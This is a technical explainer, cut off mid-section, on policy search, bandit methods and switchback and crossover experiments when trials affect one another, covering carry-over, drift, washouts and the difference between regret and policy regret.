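# Policy search when testing changes the environment it is testing

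## How policy search works and what it assumes about trials

Policy search means trying out candidate policies and comparing their results to find a good one. A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, such as switching the heating on below 18 degrees and off above 20, or sending the nearest free taxi to each caller. The environment is whatever the policy acts on and whatever produces its results. For a taxi firm, it includes the streets, drivers and passengers. A trial is a period in which someone runs a candidate policy in the real environment and scores it.

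People search like this when they cannot calculate the best policy. *Policy Search in Continuous Action Domains* (Sigaud and Stulp, 2018), a survey for roboticists, treats the link between a policy and its score as a black box. Nobody has a formula for it, so the searcher runs a policy, reads the score, adjusts the policy and runs it again. Chemical engineers work the same way. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a stirred-tank reactor whose controller combined a neural network with a conventional feedback loop. Gradient-based methods could not tune the conventional part, but an evolutionary search could tune both because it needs only scores.

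### Three families of search

The simplest family of policy search methods is generate-and-test, which proposes a candidate, scores it, and keeps the best so far. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon gave the classic account in their *1975 ACM Turing Award Lecture* (1976). They held that stating a problem means specifying a test that solutions must pass and a generator that produces candidates.

In *EliteTable*, Farmer (2026) had a language model write small control programs for six simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart and landing a spacecraft. The model wrote fifty new programs each round. Each program's score was its average over the same ten simulated episodes. A table kept the ten best programs, old or new, as material for the next round. Sixty searches used 30,000 candidate slots and close to 300,000 episodes. Every episode began with a reset, which returns the environment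 to a fixed starting state.

An old program keeps its place in the table until enough new ones beat its score, so the best score on record can never fall. Farmer states that this holds "assuming previously recorded evaluations remain unchanged". This condition is easy to meet in a simulator. *Organon* (2026), another account of program search, includes it in the problem definition by requiring an evaluator that stays fixed for the whole run. Even then, recorded scores can be misleading. On a task that involves swinging up a two-link arm, scores rose during Farmer's searches, yet six of the ten final winners did worse on fresh episodes than the first-round winners. The programs may have overfitted to their ten test episodes, though with only ten searches the decline could also be chance.

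In a sequential search, the next candidate depends on the earlier scores. Farmer's later rounds are sequential because they edit the best programs so far. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, presented this approach as a break with the statistical habit of fixing the size and make-up of a sample before the experiment began. The new theory let both depend on the observations as they came in. In what Sigaud and Stulp call truly random search, the last score has no influence on the next candidate. This is wasteful, but it needs no assumption about how scores vary from one policy to another. All the other methods rely on some smoothness around the good policies.

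Bayesian optimisation gets the most out of each trial, at least when a policy has few adjustable numbers. The searcher keeps a statistical model that predicts a score for every candidate, tried or untried, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The next trial goes to a candidate with a high predicted score, a large uncertainty, or some of both. *FigBO* (2025) gives the usual set-up,

$$y = f(x) + \varepsilon,$$

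where $x$ is the candidate, $y$ the observed score and $\varepsilon$ random noise that averages zero. The function $f$ takes the candidate and nothing else. It has no place for the date, or for what ran the day before. Sigaud and Stulp describe a further economy that rests on the same footing: keep an archive of candidates and scores, and look a score up instead of running the policy again.

Bandit methods are for searches in which every trial's payoff counts. The name comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. In Robbins's version, a player has two coins of unknown bias and a fixed number of tosses, and wins a dollar for each head. The player only has to choose which coin to toss each time, and never has to judge which is better at the end. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) credits Robbins with introducing the problem,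 while Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, traces its study back to Thompson's 1933 work, which was motivated by medical trials.

In the basic bandit problem, as Slivkins sets it out, the searcher has $K$ options ("arms") and $T$ rounds, picks one arm per round and sees the payoff of that arm only. Each arm has its own fixed distribution of payoffs. The usual yardstick is regret, the shortfall against the best fixed option:

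$$R(T) = \mu^* T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t),$$

where $\mu(a_t)$ is the mean payoff of the arm chosen in round $t$ and $\mu^*$ is the highest mean. One simple method tries every arm equally often and then stays with the winner. Its regret grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. A better method for two arms alternates them and puts a margin of error of $\sqrt{2\log T/n}$ around each average after $n$ uses. Once the two ranges no longer overlap, the searcher drops the lower arm for good. Regret then grows only about as fast as $\sqrt{T}$.

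Robbins proposed two rules for choosing between the coins. The first is to stay with a coin after a head and switch after a tail. In the long run, this earns at most about 17 cents a toss less than always tossing the better coin, while simple alternation can earn 50 cents less. The second rule tosses each coin at preset, increasingly rare times and otherwise uses the coin with the better average so far. Robbins showed that its average winnings converge to those of the better coin.

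### The shared assumption

All of these methods treat the score as a property of the candidate. To put that precisely, let $J_t(\pi;\,h)$ be the expected score of policy $\pi$ in trial $t$ when the earlier trials ran the sequence of policies $h$, averaged over whatever noise is fresh in that trial. The assumption is that

$$J_t(\pi;\,h) = J(\pi)\quad\text{for every } t \text{ and every } h.$$

An environment that satisfies this is stationary, meaning the same policy has the same expected result whenever someone tries it. Scores may still vary widely around that expected result from trial to trial.

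The equation can fail because the expected score depends on the date $t$ or on $h$. If the score depends on the date alone, the environment drifts but remains oblivious, meaning that the searcher's actions don't affect how it changes. If the score depends on $h$, the environment is reactive and the trials have carry-over, meaning that one trial affects the results of later ones.

The words "expected" and "fresh" matter here because whether an environment "changes" can depend on how it is described. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2023) gives the example of an option whose chance of paying out is reset each period to 0 or 1, with equal probability. This can be described as a chance that keeps changing or as a fair coin that never changes, and no run of payoffs could tell the two descriptions apart. Under the common definition, which asks whether the payoff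 distribution changes over time, the option counts as both stationary and non-stationary. For a searcher it is a fair coin. If the chance were reset only once in a hundred periods, the option would have long good and bad spells, and a comparison made during one of them could mislead.

### Selection and control

Abram Demski's essay *Selection vs Control* helps show when the assumption is safe. A selection process can evaluate any option at any time. Evaluating one option does not change the quality of the next, and only the final output matters. Demski's main example is simulated annealing, a computer routine that repeatedly proposes and scores solutions. A control process follows a single path. A heat-seeking missile, for example, flies only once, and each correction affects both how close it comes to the target and which corrections it can still make.

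A bandit problem has features of both selection and control. As in selection, past choices don't change the options, apart from noise. But the searcher actually receives every payoff, good or bad, so Demski classes the problem as control.

Trials can also affect one another when the payoff during testing hardly matters. Suppose a city tests two traffic-light schemes for a month each before it fixes one for ten years. The payoff during those two months is small compared with the payoff over the decade, so in that respect the city is selecting. But drivers who found new routes under the first scheme will still use some of them during the second trial, and this will affect the second scheme's score. Demski mentions searches whose objective depends on the choices made along the way, but sets them aside as an oddity of decision theory. They are an oddity inside a computer, but they are ordinary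 when the trials involve drivers, customers or machinery. A reader's comment on the essay makes a similar objection to its use of natural selection as an example of selection, because earlier products of evolution make up much of the environment in which later ones must survive.

It also matters whether the search runs in the world or in a model of it. Someone who wants the heaviest stone under a weight limit can try the stones on a balance, or weigh each one once, enter the weights in a spreadsheet and search that. The search procedure can be the same in both cases, but handling crumbly stones wears them down, while reading one row of a spreadsheet doesn't change the others. The spreadsheet takes more work to prepare and can introduce errors, but it can also be used to answer other questions about the same stones. The builder of a model can therefore make the search stationary, which is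 convenient but proves nothing about the world. Demski makes the general point that such a search can do only as well as its model, while the true consequences of the choice are what matter.

### A small example that goes wrong

In an example with two policies and no noise, policy A yields 10 in each period it runs and lowers the next period's payoff by 2, whichever policy runs then. Policy B yields 9 and has no after-effect.

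If a test alternates policies A and B, every A-period follows a B-period and scores the full 10, while every B-period follows an A-period and scores 7. In steady use, A reduces its own later scores and yields 8 after its first period, while B yields 9. The test wrongly ranks A above B because the damage A does lowers B's scores rather than A's.

| How the policies run | Average for A | Average for B | Apparent winner |
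|---|---|---|---|
| Alternated every period | 10 | 7 | A by 3 |
| Chosen by coin toss every period | 9 | 8 | A by 1 |
| Each used steadily | 8 | 9 | B by 1 |

Let $a$ and $b$ be the direct payoffs of A and B, and let $c$ be the harm that A does to the following period. Under alternation, A's measured advantage is $a-b+c$, but in steady use it is $a-b-c$. Alternation therefore overstates A's advantage by $2c$, and it picks the wrong policy whenever the direct payoffs differ by less than $c$. Choosing the policy by coin toss each period only partly corrects this. Half the A-periods and half the B-periods then follow an A, so the harm lowers both averages equally and the measured difference is $a-b$, which leaves out the harm that is the reason to avoid A.

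More data does not help either. Suppose a searcher applies the elimination method for two arms over 10,000 periods, with payoffs divided by ten to fit the scale from 0 to 1 that Slivkins uses. The margins separate after about 820 uses of each policy. The searcher drops B with great confidence and runs A for the remaining 8,360 periods or so, at 8 a period. That is less than the 8.5 that the alternation itself was earning. (The measure that registers the loss against steady use of B is policy regret.)

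Robbins's convergent rule does no better, provided its scheduled trials of B are far enough apart that each follows an A. Those trials score 7 every time. A's running average falls towards 8, which is still above B's score, so the rule stays with A indefinitely. A generate-and-test search with an archive would get stuck sooner, because it would record 10 for A and 7 for B and not run either again.

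### Four kinds of after-effect

The harm in the example lasts exactly one period. The standard term for this is bounded memory with $m = 1$, because the environment's response depends only on the current action and the previous one. Real after-effects are seldom this simple, and how to handle them depends on whether and how they end.

Many of these changes fade. *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) discusses a ride-hailing platform that alternates between two rules for matching cars to passengers, a design called a switchback. The greedy rule always sends the nearest car. The optimised rule sometimes sends a car from slightly further away, to keep the nearer one for a place where demand will soon be high. After each switch, the greedy rule does unusually well because it starts with cars the optimised rule has placed well, while the optimised rule has to start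 with cars the greedy rule has left badly placed. The comparison can therefore badly understate the benefit of the optimised rule, as with B above.

In Hu and Wager's model, the influence of an action shrinks with the number of periods $s$ since it happened, at least as fast as $e^{-s/t_{\text{mix}}}$, where $t_{\text{mix}}$ is a constant of the system called its mixing time. At most about 5% of the influence is left after three mixing times. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) instead assumes that effects stop entirely after some number of periods. Glynn, Johari and Rasouli (2020), in *Adaptive Experimental Design with Temporal Interference*, cite reports of bias from such lingering effects in ride-sharing, delivery services and advertising auctions.

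Other effects build up with use. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a listener who tires of a genre because the service keeps recommending it. *Rising Rested Bandits* (2024) studies options that improve with each use, by smaller and smaller amounts. In these "rested" models, an option's payoff depends on how often the searcher has used it, not on how much time has passed. Waiting for the effect to wear off makes sense on the ride-hailing platform but would be useless here. Hu and Wager state that their assumption excludes effects that accumulate or persist.

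People and programs also respond to a policy. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) uses the example of surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high. Higher fares gradually attract more drivers, which shortens waits and improves the results. A short trial would include the higher fares but miss most of the extra drivers. Because drivers have their own aims, their response is harder to predict than the wear on a machine. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses the term "endogenous non-stationarity" for change that a policy causes by provoking strategic responses, and warns that stronger policies may provoke larger responses. If so, the candidate policies that score highest in trials may also be the least likely to keep those scores.

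The remaining kind is permanent damage. A fare experiment may drive a town's last few drivers out of the trade, or a new control setting may crack a boiler. In such a situation, called a trap, the searcher can no longer reach the best long-run result. Much of the theory assumes there are no traps. Glynn and colleagues, for instance, assume that under either policy the system can eventually get from any state to any other. That is reasonable for cars circulating in a city, but anyone applying the results to a boiler has to check it first.

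### Change that would have happened anyway

Environments also change for reasons unrelated to the trials, as when taxi demand rises before Christmas. This is drift, which would have happened whatever trials the searcher ran. An after-effect is a difference that other trials would have prevented. Seznec and colleagues compare their bored listener, an example of an after-effect, with content that goes out of date, an example of drift. Ratings fall in both cases, but only the listener would have stayed interested if the service had played something else.

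*Learning under Distributional Drift* (2025) combines after-effects and drift in one expression. The next state of the environment is $F(\theta_t, u_t, \eta_t)$, where $\theta_t$ is the present state, $u_t$ is the searcher's action and $\eta_t$ is the sum of outside influences. After-effects enter through $u_t$ and drift through $\eta_t$. Much work on "non-stationary" problems allows only for drift. In the formal definition that Liu and colleagues use, every option has a payoff for every period regardless of what the searcher chooses, so an option can get worse over time, but not because it was used. A proof that a method works for bandits that are non-stationary in this sense does not guarantee that it will work for the taxi firm.

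Hu and Wager allow for both and treat them separately. They ask how outcomes would have differed if one policy or the other had been used throughout, under the same sequence of weather, holidays and other outside events. An experiment run in December 2025 estimates that difference for December 2025, and applying the estimate to July requires further assumptions about how conditions differ.

The two problems also need different remedies. Suppose every payoff in the example falls by a hundredth each period because the market is shrinking. Choosing between the policies by coin toss spreads the decline evenly over both, so over a long test it hardly affects the gap between them. But the coin toss still leaves A ahead of B by 1, although A is behind by 1 in steady use.

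## Checking whether trials affect one another

The easiest check is to run a candidate again later and compare the two scores. If they differ by more than noise can explain, the environment is not stationary, and early scores no longer reliably predict later ones.

A repeated trial has to follow a different candidate than the original trial did. In the running example, policy A scores 10 but lowers the next period's score by 2, while policy B scores 9 and doesn't affect the next period. Strict alternation therefore gives A 10 and B 7 every time, so the scores are repeatable but rank the policies wrongly. Running A twice in a row would reveal the problem, because it would score 10 and then 8. Repeats should also come at irregular intervals, because if a candidate always runs on Mondays, its scores may be consistent but not hold for other days.

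We can't tell from a change in A's score alone what caused it. The market may have shrunk, the earlier trial of A may have hurt A's later results, or a trial of another candidate in between may have hurt them.

### Reversing the order

Suppose two similar towns have both been running an older policy with no after-effect. One now tries A and then B, and the other tries B and then A.

| Order | First period | Second period | A's lead | Town's total |
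|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A scores 10 | B scores 7 | 3 | 17 |
| B, then A | B scores 9 | A scores 10 | 1 | 19 |

Each town has run each policy once, so without carry-over the totals should match. They differ by 2, which is how much running A first lowered B's payoff in the first town. Drift that affects both towns equally does not change this difference. If every payoff fell by 1 in the second period, the totals would be 16 and 18, still 2 apart.

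Averaging A's lead over the two orders cancels any general decline between the periods, because the decline raises A's lead in one order and lowers it equally in the other, as the textbook chapter *Crossover trials* shows. Averaging does not cancel carry-over, which shifts the average by half the difference between the two carry-overs, according to Ocaña, Sánchez and Carrasco in *Carryover negligibility and relevance in bioequivalence studies*. Here that difference is 2, so the average lead is 2 even though A's direct advantage is only 1 and A is behind in steady use.

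Unequal totals can also arise when the trials don't affect one another. The second town may be richer, a difference that would average out only with more randomly assigned towns. Or B may have done badly in the first town because it works poorly in rain and the second week was wet. In the *CONSORT 2010 statement*, a guideline for reporting medical trials of this kind, Dwan, Li and colleagues (2019) point out that two orders over two periods cannot separate this sort of interaction from carry-over.

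### Sorting scores by predecessor

A longer test in random order gives the searcher more to work with. If a coin toss picks the policy each period, four kinds of period turn up about equally often:

| Policy running now | After an A-period | After a B-period | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| B | 7 | 9 | 8 |

The averages put A ahead by 1, as before, because A's harm is split between the two policies' scores. In steady use, each policy follows itself, and comparing them that way correctly puts B ahead by 1, since B after B scores 9 and A after A scores 8.

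In terms of the direct payoffs $a$ and $b$ and the harm $c$, the plain averages differ by $a-b$, while sorting by predecessor gives

$$(a-c)-b = a-b-c,$$

which is the difference in steady use. The table also gives a direct measure of carry-over, because either policy scores 2 less after A than after B. As with the plain averages, gradual drift affects all four groups about equally in a long test.

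Half the periods go unused, so the test has to run about twice as long for the same precision. If carry-over lasts $m$ periods, a score is usable only when the same policy has run for the last $m+1$ periods, including the present one. When a coin toss picks the policy each period, that is a fraction $2^{-m}$ of periods, or one in 32 when $m=5$.

Looking back too few periods removes only part of the error. Suppose A also takes a further 1 off the result two periods later. In steady use, A would then earn 7 and B would earn 9. Sorting by only the preceding period gives averages of 7.5 for A and 8.5 for B, because half the periods in each group come two periods after a use of A. The ranking is right, but the gap is half its true size.

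When trials run in many places at once, the design can include this comparison. *Sequentially-Rerandomized Switchback Experiments* (2026) groups units, such as cities, by the policy they ran last, then randomises within each group. This produces comparable groups of units that stayed on the same policy. The method mainly covers carry-over from the period just before.

### Keeping one unit untouched

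None of these checks measures drift directly. That requires a comparable unit that stays on its old policy throughout. Suppose a town switches from B to A, and its first two scores under A are 10 and 7.5. Over the same two periods, a second town that stays with B scores 9 and then 8.5 because the whole market is shrinking. The first town's score fell by 2.5 and the second's by 0.5, so A caused the remaining drop of 2.

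This comparison only works if outside events affect both towns alike and the trials in one town do not affect the other. Two halves of a city would be a poor choice for a taxi test, because drivers cross between them. The comparison also cannot show which of several earlier trials caused the damage, or whether the effect will wear off.

Health researchers sometimes use a rolling version called the stepped-wedge trial (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024, *Including variants on randomized trials*). Every group of patients starts on the old treatment, and the groups switch to the new one in random order until none are left on the old one. Groups that are still waiting to switch serve as the untouched comparison. Because the new treatment is more common late in the trial, a plain comparison of old and new periods mixes the treatment's effect with anything else that changed over time, so the analysis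 has to adjust for those changes. There is also no untouched group left by the end of the trial.

Drift is easily mistaken for carry-over when there is no untouched control to compare against. *Testing for carryover effects after cessation of treatments* simulated blood-pressure trials in which patients received treatments in sequence, and tested five rules for detecting carry-over. All five gave false positives more often than the intended 5% of the time. The rate came close to 5% mainly when patients' blood pressure had no underlying trend.

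### Switchback experiments

Switchback experiments suit searches with only one environment, such as a single city whose drivers and passengers all affect one another. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the method to farm experiments of 1938 and 1941. It describes the main design problem as a trade-off between switching often, which keeps the two policies balanced over time, and running each policy for longer, which lets the effects of the previous one fade.

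Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao, in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out the best compromise under two assumptions. Future assignments do not affect present results, and neither do assignments more than $m$ periods back. Within those $m$ periods, the carry-over can take any form. Their estimate is a general version of sorting by predecessor:

$$\hat\tau=\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}Y_t\left(\frac{A_t}{\Pr(A_t=1)}-\frac{B_t}{\Pr(B_t=1)}\right).$$

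Here $Y_t$ is the score in period $t$, and $A_t$ is 1 if policy A ran in that period and in each of the $m$ periods before it, and 0 otherwise. $B_t$ is defined the same way for policy B. Dividing by the probabilities corrects for how often the design produces such unbroken runs.

The best design, meaning the one with the smallest worst-case variance, tosses a fair coin every $m$ periods, except that the first and last blocks are twice as long. With 12 periods and $m=2$, the tosses come at periods 1, 5, 7 and 9. A middle block is too short to give a usable score unless the previous toss came out the same way, which happens half the time. Even so, this design is much better than tossing every period when $m$ is large.

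In simulations with 120 periods and $m=2$, tossing the coin every period produced a mean squared error 28% to 32% larger than the best design did. Tossing it every three periods produced an error only 1% to 2% larger. The exact schedule therefore matters less than avoiding very frequent switches.

A wrong guess about $m$ can do more harm. In one set of simulations, carry-over lasted two periods and the true effect was 3. An experiment designed for three periods of carry-over gave an average estimate of 3, but its variance rose from about 8 to 12. An experiment designed for one period gave an average estimate of 2, and its variance of only 4 made this wrong answer look more precise than the correct one.

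In the simulated worst case, every score was 10 under either policy, so the true effect was zero, but the estimate was typically off by about 5. If A happens to get more unbroken runs than B, the formula counts part of the ordinary score of 10 as an effect of A. Comparing the plain averages of the two groups, as in the table above, avoids this error but introduces a small bias.

*Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025) gives each city its own series of coin tosses when tests run in many cities at once. Its definition of a valid design excludes fixed cycles, such as the strict alternation that misled the searcher in the running example.

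### Testing how long carry-over lasts

Since so much depends on $m$, it would be useful to measure it. Bojinov and colleagues propose running two experiments, on separate units or in well-separated stretches of time, one designed for a carry-over of $p_1$ periods and the other for a longer one of $p_2$. If carry-over ends within $p_1$ periods, both experiments estimate the same effect. They then divide the difference between the estimates by its standard error, and a large ratio indicates that carry-over lasts longer than $p_1$.

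This takes a great deal of data. The simulations had a true carry-over of two periods and tested the false claim that it lasted at most one. Each length was tried in a single simulated run:

| Periods in each experiment | p-value for the false claim |
|---|---|
| 120 | 0.350 |
| 210 | 0.182 |
| 1,020 | 0.163 |
| 2,010 | 0.037 |

The test rejected the claim at the usual 5% level only in the longest run. Bojinov and colleagues advise making each experiment more than 100 times as long as the carry-over. Their example suggests this can be far too short, because the test still missed the carry-over in a run of 1,020 periods, which is 510 times as long as the carry-over.

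*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (Liu and Zhong, 2026) develops a test that needs only one experiment. The test divides the timeline into sections before the experiment starts. In every second section, it drops the first $m$ periods and averages the rest. If carry-over ends within $m$ periods, that average cannot depend on which policy ran just before the section began. The test compares the averages from sections that followed one policy with those from sections that followed the other, then repeats the random assignment many times by computer to see how large a gap chance alone would produce. It keeps its stated error rate even in small experiments and needs no model of how scores behave.

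The searcher starts with the smallest candidate value of $m$ and tries larger ones until the test fails to reject one. The rejected values set a lower limit on how long carry-over lasts. The first value the test fails to reject is not an estimate of $m$, because the test may have had too little data to reject it.

In Liu and Zhong's example, a ride-hailing firm compares fares of \$2 and \$2.20 a mile over 20,000 requests, but it sets the fare for blocks of 1,000 at a time, so it has only 20 independent coin tosses. With the blocks paired into ten sections, the test can toss only five coins again, which gives 32 possible patterns. The smallest p-value a two-sided test can produce is then 2/32, or about 0.06, so it cannot detect carry-over at the 5% level, however strong the effect. Making each block its own section raises the number of patterns to 1,024.

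Unlike machines, the riders in this example can react to a trial before it starts. A rider who hears that the fare will drop in the next block may turn down a ride now, which changes the result of the current trial. Liu and Zhong's separate test for this checks whether scores just before a switch are related to the policy that comes next. The problem is less likely if the firm keeps the schedule secret.

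### Crossover trials and the washout

Medical researchers have long dealt with this problem. In a crossover trial, each patient receives two treatments in random order. Each patient serves as their own comparison, so the trial needs fewer people. Dwan and colleagues recommend the design for stable, chronic conditions and for treatments with short-lived, reversible effects. It is unsuitable when the first treatment may cure the patient.

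The usual protection against carry-over is a washout, a gap between treatments that lets the first one wear off. For a drug, a common rule is to wait at least five half-lives, after which about 3% of the drug remains. Even a long gap can be too short for some people. Ocaña and colleagues describe a study of 18 healthy volunteers in which five still had a detectable amount of the first dose in their blood after 21 days. The study linked slow clearance of the drug to a genetic variant.

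Researchers often give no reason for the washout length they chose. *Design issues in crossover trials involving patients with Parkinson's disease* reviewed 18 crossover trials of drugs, with washouts of one day to 12 weeks, and 16 of them did not justify the length. It also reviewed 18 trials of exercise, brain stimulation and other non-drug treatments, nine of which had no washout.

Stopping treatment can also harm patients. *Digital N‐of‐1 trials and their application in experimental physiology* describes a compromise called an analytic washout, in which the next treatment starts straight away and the analysis leaves out the early measurements. Liu and Zhong do the same in their main test, discarding the first $m$ periods of each stretch. A taxi firm could hardly close for a day between policies, so it would have to use an analytic washout.

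A washout protects a policy from its predecessor but not from itself, and this matters when a searcher borrows the method. Suppose an idle period after each trial in the running example absorbs A's harm. A now scores 10, B scores 9, and A wins, although steady use would still favour B. The trial has to be long enough for A's effect on its own later scores to appear, and the searcher should count only those later scores. With two periods per trial and only the second counted, A scores 8 and B scores 9. (How long to run each candidate is the subject of a later section.)

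### Why not test first and then choose the analysis?

For years, statisticians handled possible carry-over in two stages. They first tested for it by comparing patients' totals between the two order groups, usually at a 10% significance level because the test was weak. If they found no carry-over, they compared treatments within each patient. If they found it, they discarded the second period and compared the two groups' first-period results, which no earlier treatment could have affected.

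In 1989 Peter Freeman showed that this procedure produces too many false positives. *Testing Times* (Senn, 2020) illustrates the problem with 1,000 simulated trials of 24 patients each. The treatments were equally good and there was no carry-over, so every significant difference was a false positive.

| Analysis | False positives | Trials |
|---|---|---|
| Within-patient comparison, always | 50 | 1,000 |
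| First period only, always | 53 | 1,000 |
| Two-stage procedure | 91 | 1,000 |
| Two-stage procedure, after a positive carry-over test | 48 | 99 |

The procedure nearly doubled the error rate. When the carry-over test was positive, the treatment comparison was wrong almost half the time, even though the second stage was meant to keep the trial usable in those cases.

The cause is bad luck in assigning patients. If one group has sicker people, its totals will be worse, and the first test will indicate carry-over. The procedure then compares first-period results between the same two unbalanced groups. In Senn's simulation, the two test statistics had a correlation of 0.92. The imbalance would not have affected the within-patient comparison, but the procedure discards that comparison precisely when the imbalance is large. *Do not resurrect the two-stage procedure* (Senn, 2022) reports that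 researchers were still using the method more than 30 years after Freeman's paper.

Ocaña and colleagues object to the first stage for a different reason. A test of whether carry-over is exactly zero cannot show that it is absent, and a positive result does not show that it is large enough to matter. They tried testing instead whether carry-over was small enough to ignore, but found that at any reasonable limit the test had too little power to be useful. They also found that the same amount of carry-over distorts error rates more in a larger trial, because only the random error shrinks as the trial grows.

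Checking can still be useful. The extra false positives arise because the same data are used both to select the analysis and to produce the result. A pilot run on separate units avoids that, although it may still be too small to detect anything. For switchbacks, Liu and Zhong similarly advise setting an upper limit on carry-over in advance from knowledge of the system, and not using the same scores to choose $m$ and then test the effect at that value. Senn likewise wants the case for a crossover trial to rest on biology and pharmacology. For a taxi firm, the equivalent would be data on how long cars take to redistribute themselves.

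### Fresh and chained scoring

A search may involve thousands of candidates, too many to test in every order. If the environment can be reset, the searcher can instead score one population of policies with resets and another without, then compare the two distributions of scores.

Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, did this in an artificial world of 21 cells in a ring, each holding a 0 or a 1. At each step, a fixed rule updated every cell based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. An agent sat in one cell and could move or change the cell's content. Its reward increased with the number of 1s nearby.

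He distinguished four ways to score a set of policies:

- Fresh: the world returns to its starting state before each policy.
- Random walk: the world starts afresh, but a series of random actions comes before each policy.
- Chained: the policies run one after another in random order, with no reset.
- Levin search: the policies run as a chain from the shortest program to the longest.

He ran all four but published results only for fresh and chained scoring. Every run tested 2,000 policies for 300 steps each. Of the policies, 1,900 were randomly generated programs of up to 20 instructions, and 100 were agents that acted at random, spaced evenly through the chain. He repeated the comparison under four update rules, which he treated as four environments. The averages and minimums below are for the 1,900 programs.

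| Update rule | Average, fresh | Average, chained | Lowest, fresh | Lowest, chained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 184 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 110 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 122 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 164 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0 |

Under rule 110, chaining made almost no difference. Under rule 164, it halved the average score, and a larger chain of 10,000 policies gave the same low average. Hernández-Orallo's explanation is that many policies left few 1s behind, and later policies struggled to recover. He calls an environment "spoilt" when an earlier policy has left it in a state where later ones can no longer affect their rewards. Another sign that trials affected one another under rule 164 was that the random agents scored better on average than the programs, although the two had the same average with fresh starts.

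The average score alone is not enough. Under rule 122, the average barely changed, but the lowest score fell from 0.30 to 0, so at least one policy faced conditions far worse than any policy had faced from a fresh start. Under rule 184, the average rose, so chaining can inflate scores as well as lower them.

These distributions cannot distinguish slow recovery from a trap. Hernández-Orallo could not rule out that some states full of 0s were permanent. The evenly spaced random agents amount to the same candidate repeated about every twentieth trial, so plotting their scores in the order they ran would show roughly when conditions worsened and whether they later improved.

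## Choosing a measure of success and knowing when it can be reached

When trials affect one another, the searcher needs a different measure of success from the usual one, regret. Regret can be zero even when a search collects little more than a third of the reward it could have collected. Policy regret corrects this flaw, but no search can keep it small in every reactive environment. How well a search can do in a particular environment depends mostly on how quickly the effects of past trials fade, or how quickly the searcher can undo them.

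### Two kinds of regret

Theorists treat a search as a repeated game. In each round, the searcher picks a single action or a whole policy, and the environment determines the payoff. They call the environment an "adversary", even if it has no aims, because they want guarantees that hold in the worst case.

Let $f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)$ be the payoff in round $t$ after the choices $x_1,\dots,x_t$. In an oblivious environment, only the last of these choices makes a difference. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, set two measures side by side. They work with losses. In terms of payoffs, the regret of a search that makes the (possibly random) choices $X_1,\dots,X_T$ is

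$$R(T)=\max_y\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},\,y)-\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right],$$

and its policy regret is

$$P(T)=\max_y\;\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y,\dots,y)\;-\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\right].$$

Policy regret and ordinary regret both compare the search with a single option $y$ used in every round. Policy regret uses the payoffs that $y$ would have earned if the searcher had used it from the start. Ordinary regret uses the payoff that $y$ would have earned in each round if the searcher had kept its actual choices in all earlier rounds. In an oblivious environment, earlier choices don't affect later payoffs, so the two measures are equal.

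In a reactive environment, ordinary regret compares the searcher with something that could not have happened. Suppose a taxi firm charges high fares for a year, which attracts many extra drivers. Its regret against low fares is calculated as if it had charged low fares all year and still had the extra drivers that the high fares attracted.

The running example shows how much the two measures can differ. Policy A yields 10 but reduces the next period's payoff by 2, while policy B yields 9 and has no effect on later payoffs.

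| Search | Total payoff | Regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A in every period | $8T+2$ | 0 | $T-2$ |
| B in every period | $9T$ | $T$ | 0 |

Each B-period adds 1 to regret, because A would have yielded 1 more in that period. Each A-period adds 1 to policy regret, because A yields 10 but reduces later reward by 2, for a net 8 against B's 9. (An A in the last period subtracts 1 instead, since the reduction would come after the end.) The two measures therefore add up to $T$ or $T-2$ whatever the searcher does, so no search can keep both small. "Small" here means sublinear: growing more slowly than $T$, so that the average shortfall per period shrinks towards zero. With a linear shortfall, the searcher keeps losing about the same amount per period.

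Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, state the conflict as a theorem. In some environments with a memory of two or more rounds, every search with sublinear regret has linear policy regret, and every search with sublinear policy regret has linear regret. Their proof sketch uses an environment where the reward is 1/2 for repeating an option just chosen twice, 1 for switching away from such an option, and 0 whenever the last two choices differed. The sketch overlooks a search that switches between two options after every second round. Its rewards alternate between 1 and 0, so it averages 1/2, the same as a constant choice, and its ordinary regret is below zero. The theorem is still true, because the running example is a case of it.

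A searcher can also lower ordinary regret by making the alternatives perform worse. Arora, Dekel and Tewari imagine an action that makes every option do as badly as possible in the next round. A search that repeats this action forever achieves an ideal result by the ordinary measure, even though it earns almost nothing. Its regret stays constant because in each round the other options would have earned nothing either.

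Policy regret can't be calculated from the log of a single search, because it depends on what would have happened if the searcher had used $y$ all along. The searcher has to estimate that outcome, either from separate units that each use one policy throughout or from unbroken runs long enough for earlier effects to fade. The second method requires the searcher to assume how long effects last.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against Tit-for-Tat

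de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*, use the Prisoner's Dilemma to explain why they gave up ordinary regret. In this game two players each choose to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs to the searcher are:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Searcher cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Searcher defects | 5 | 1 |

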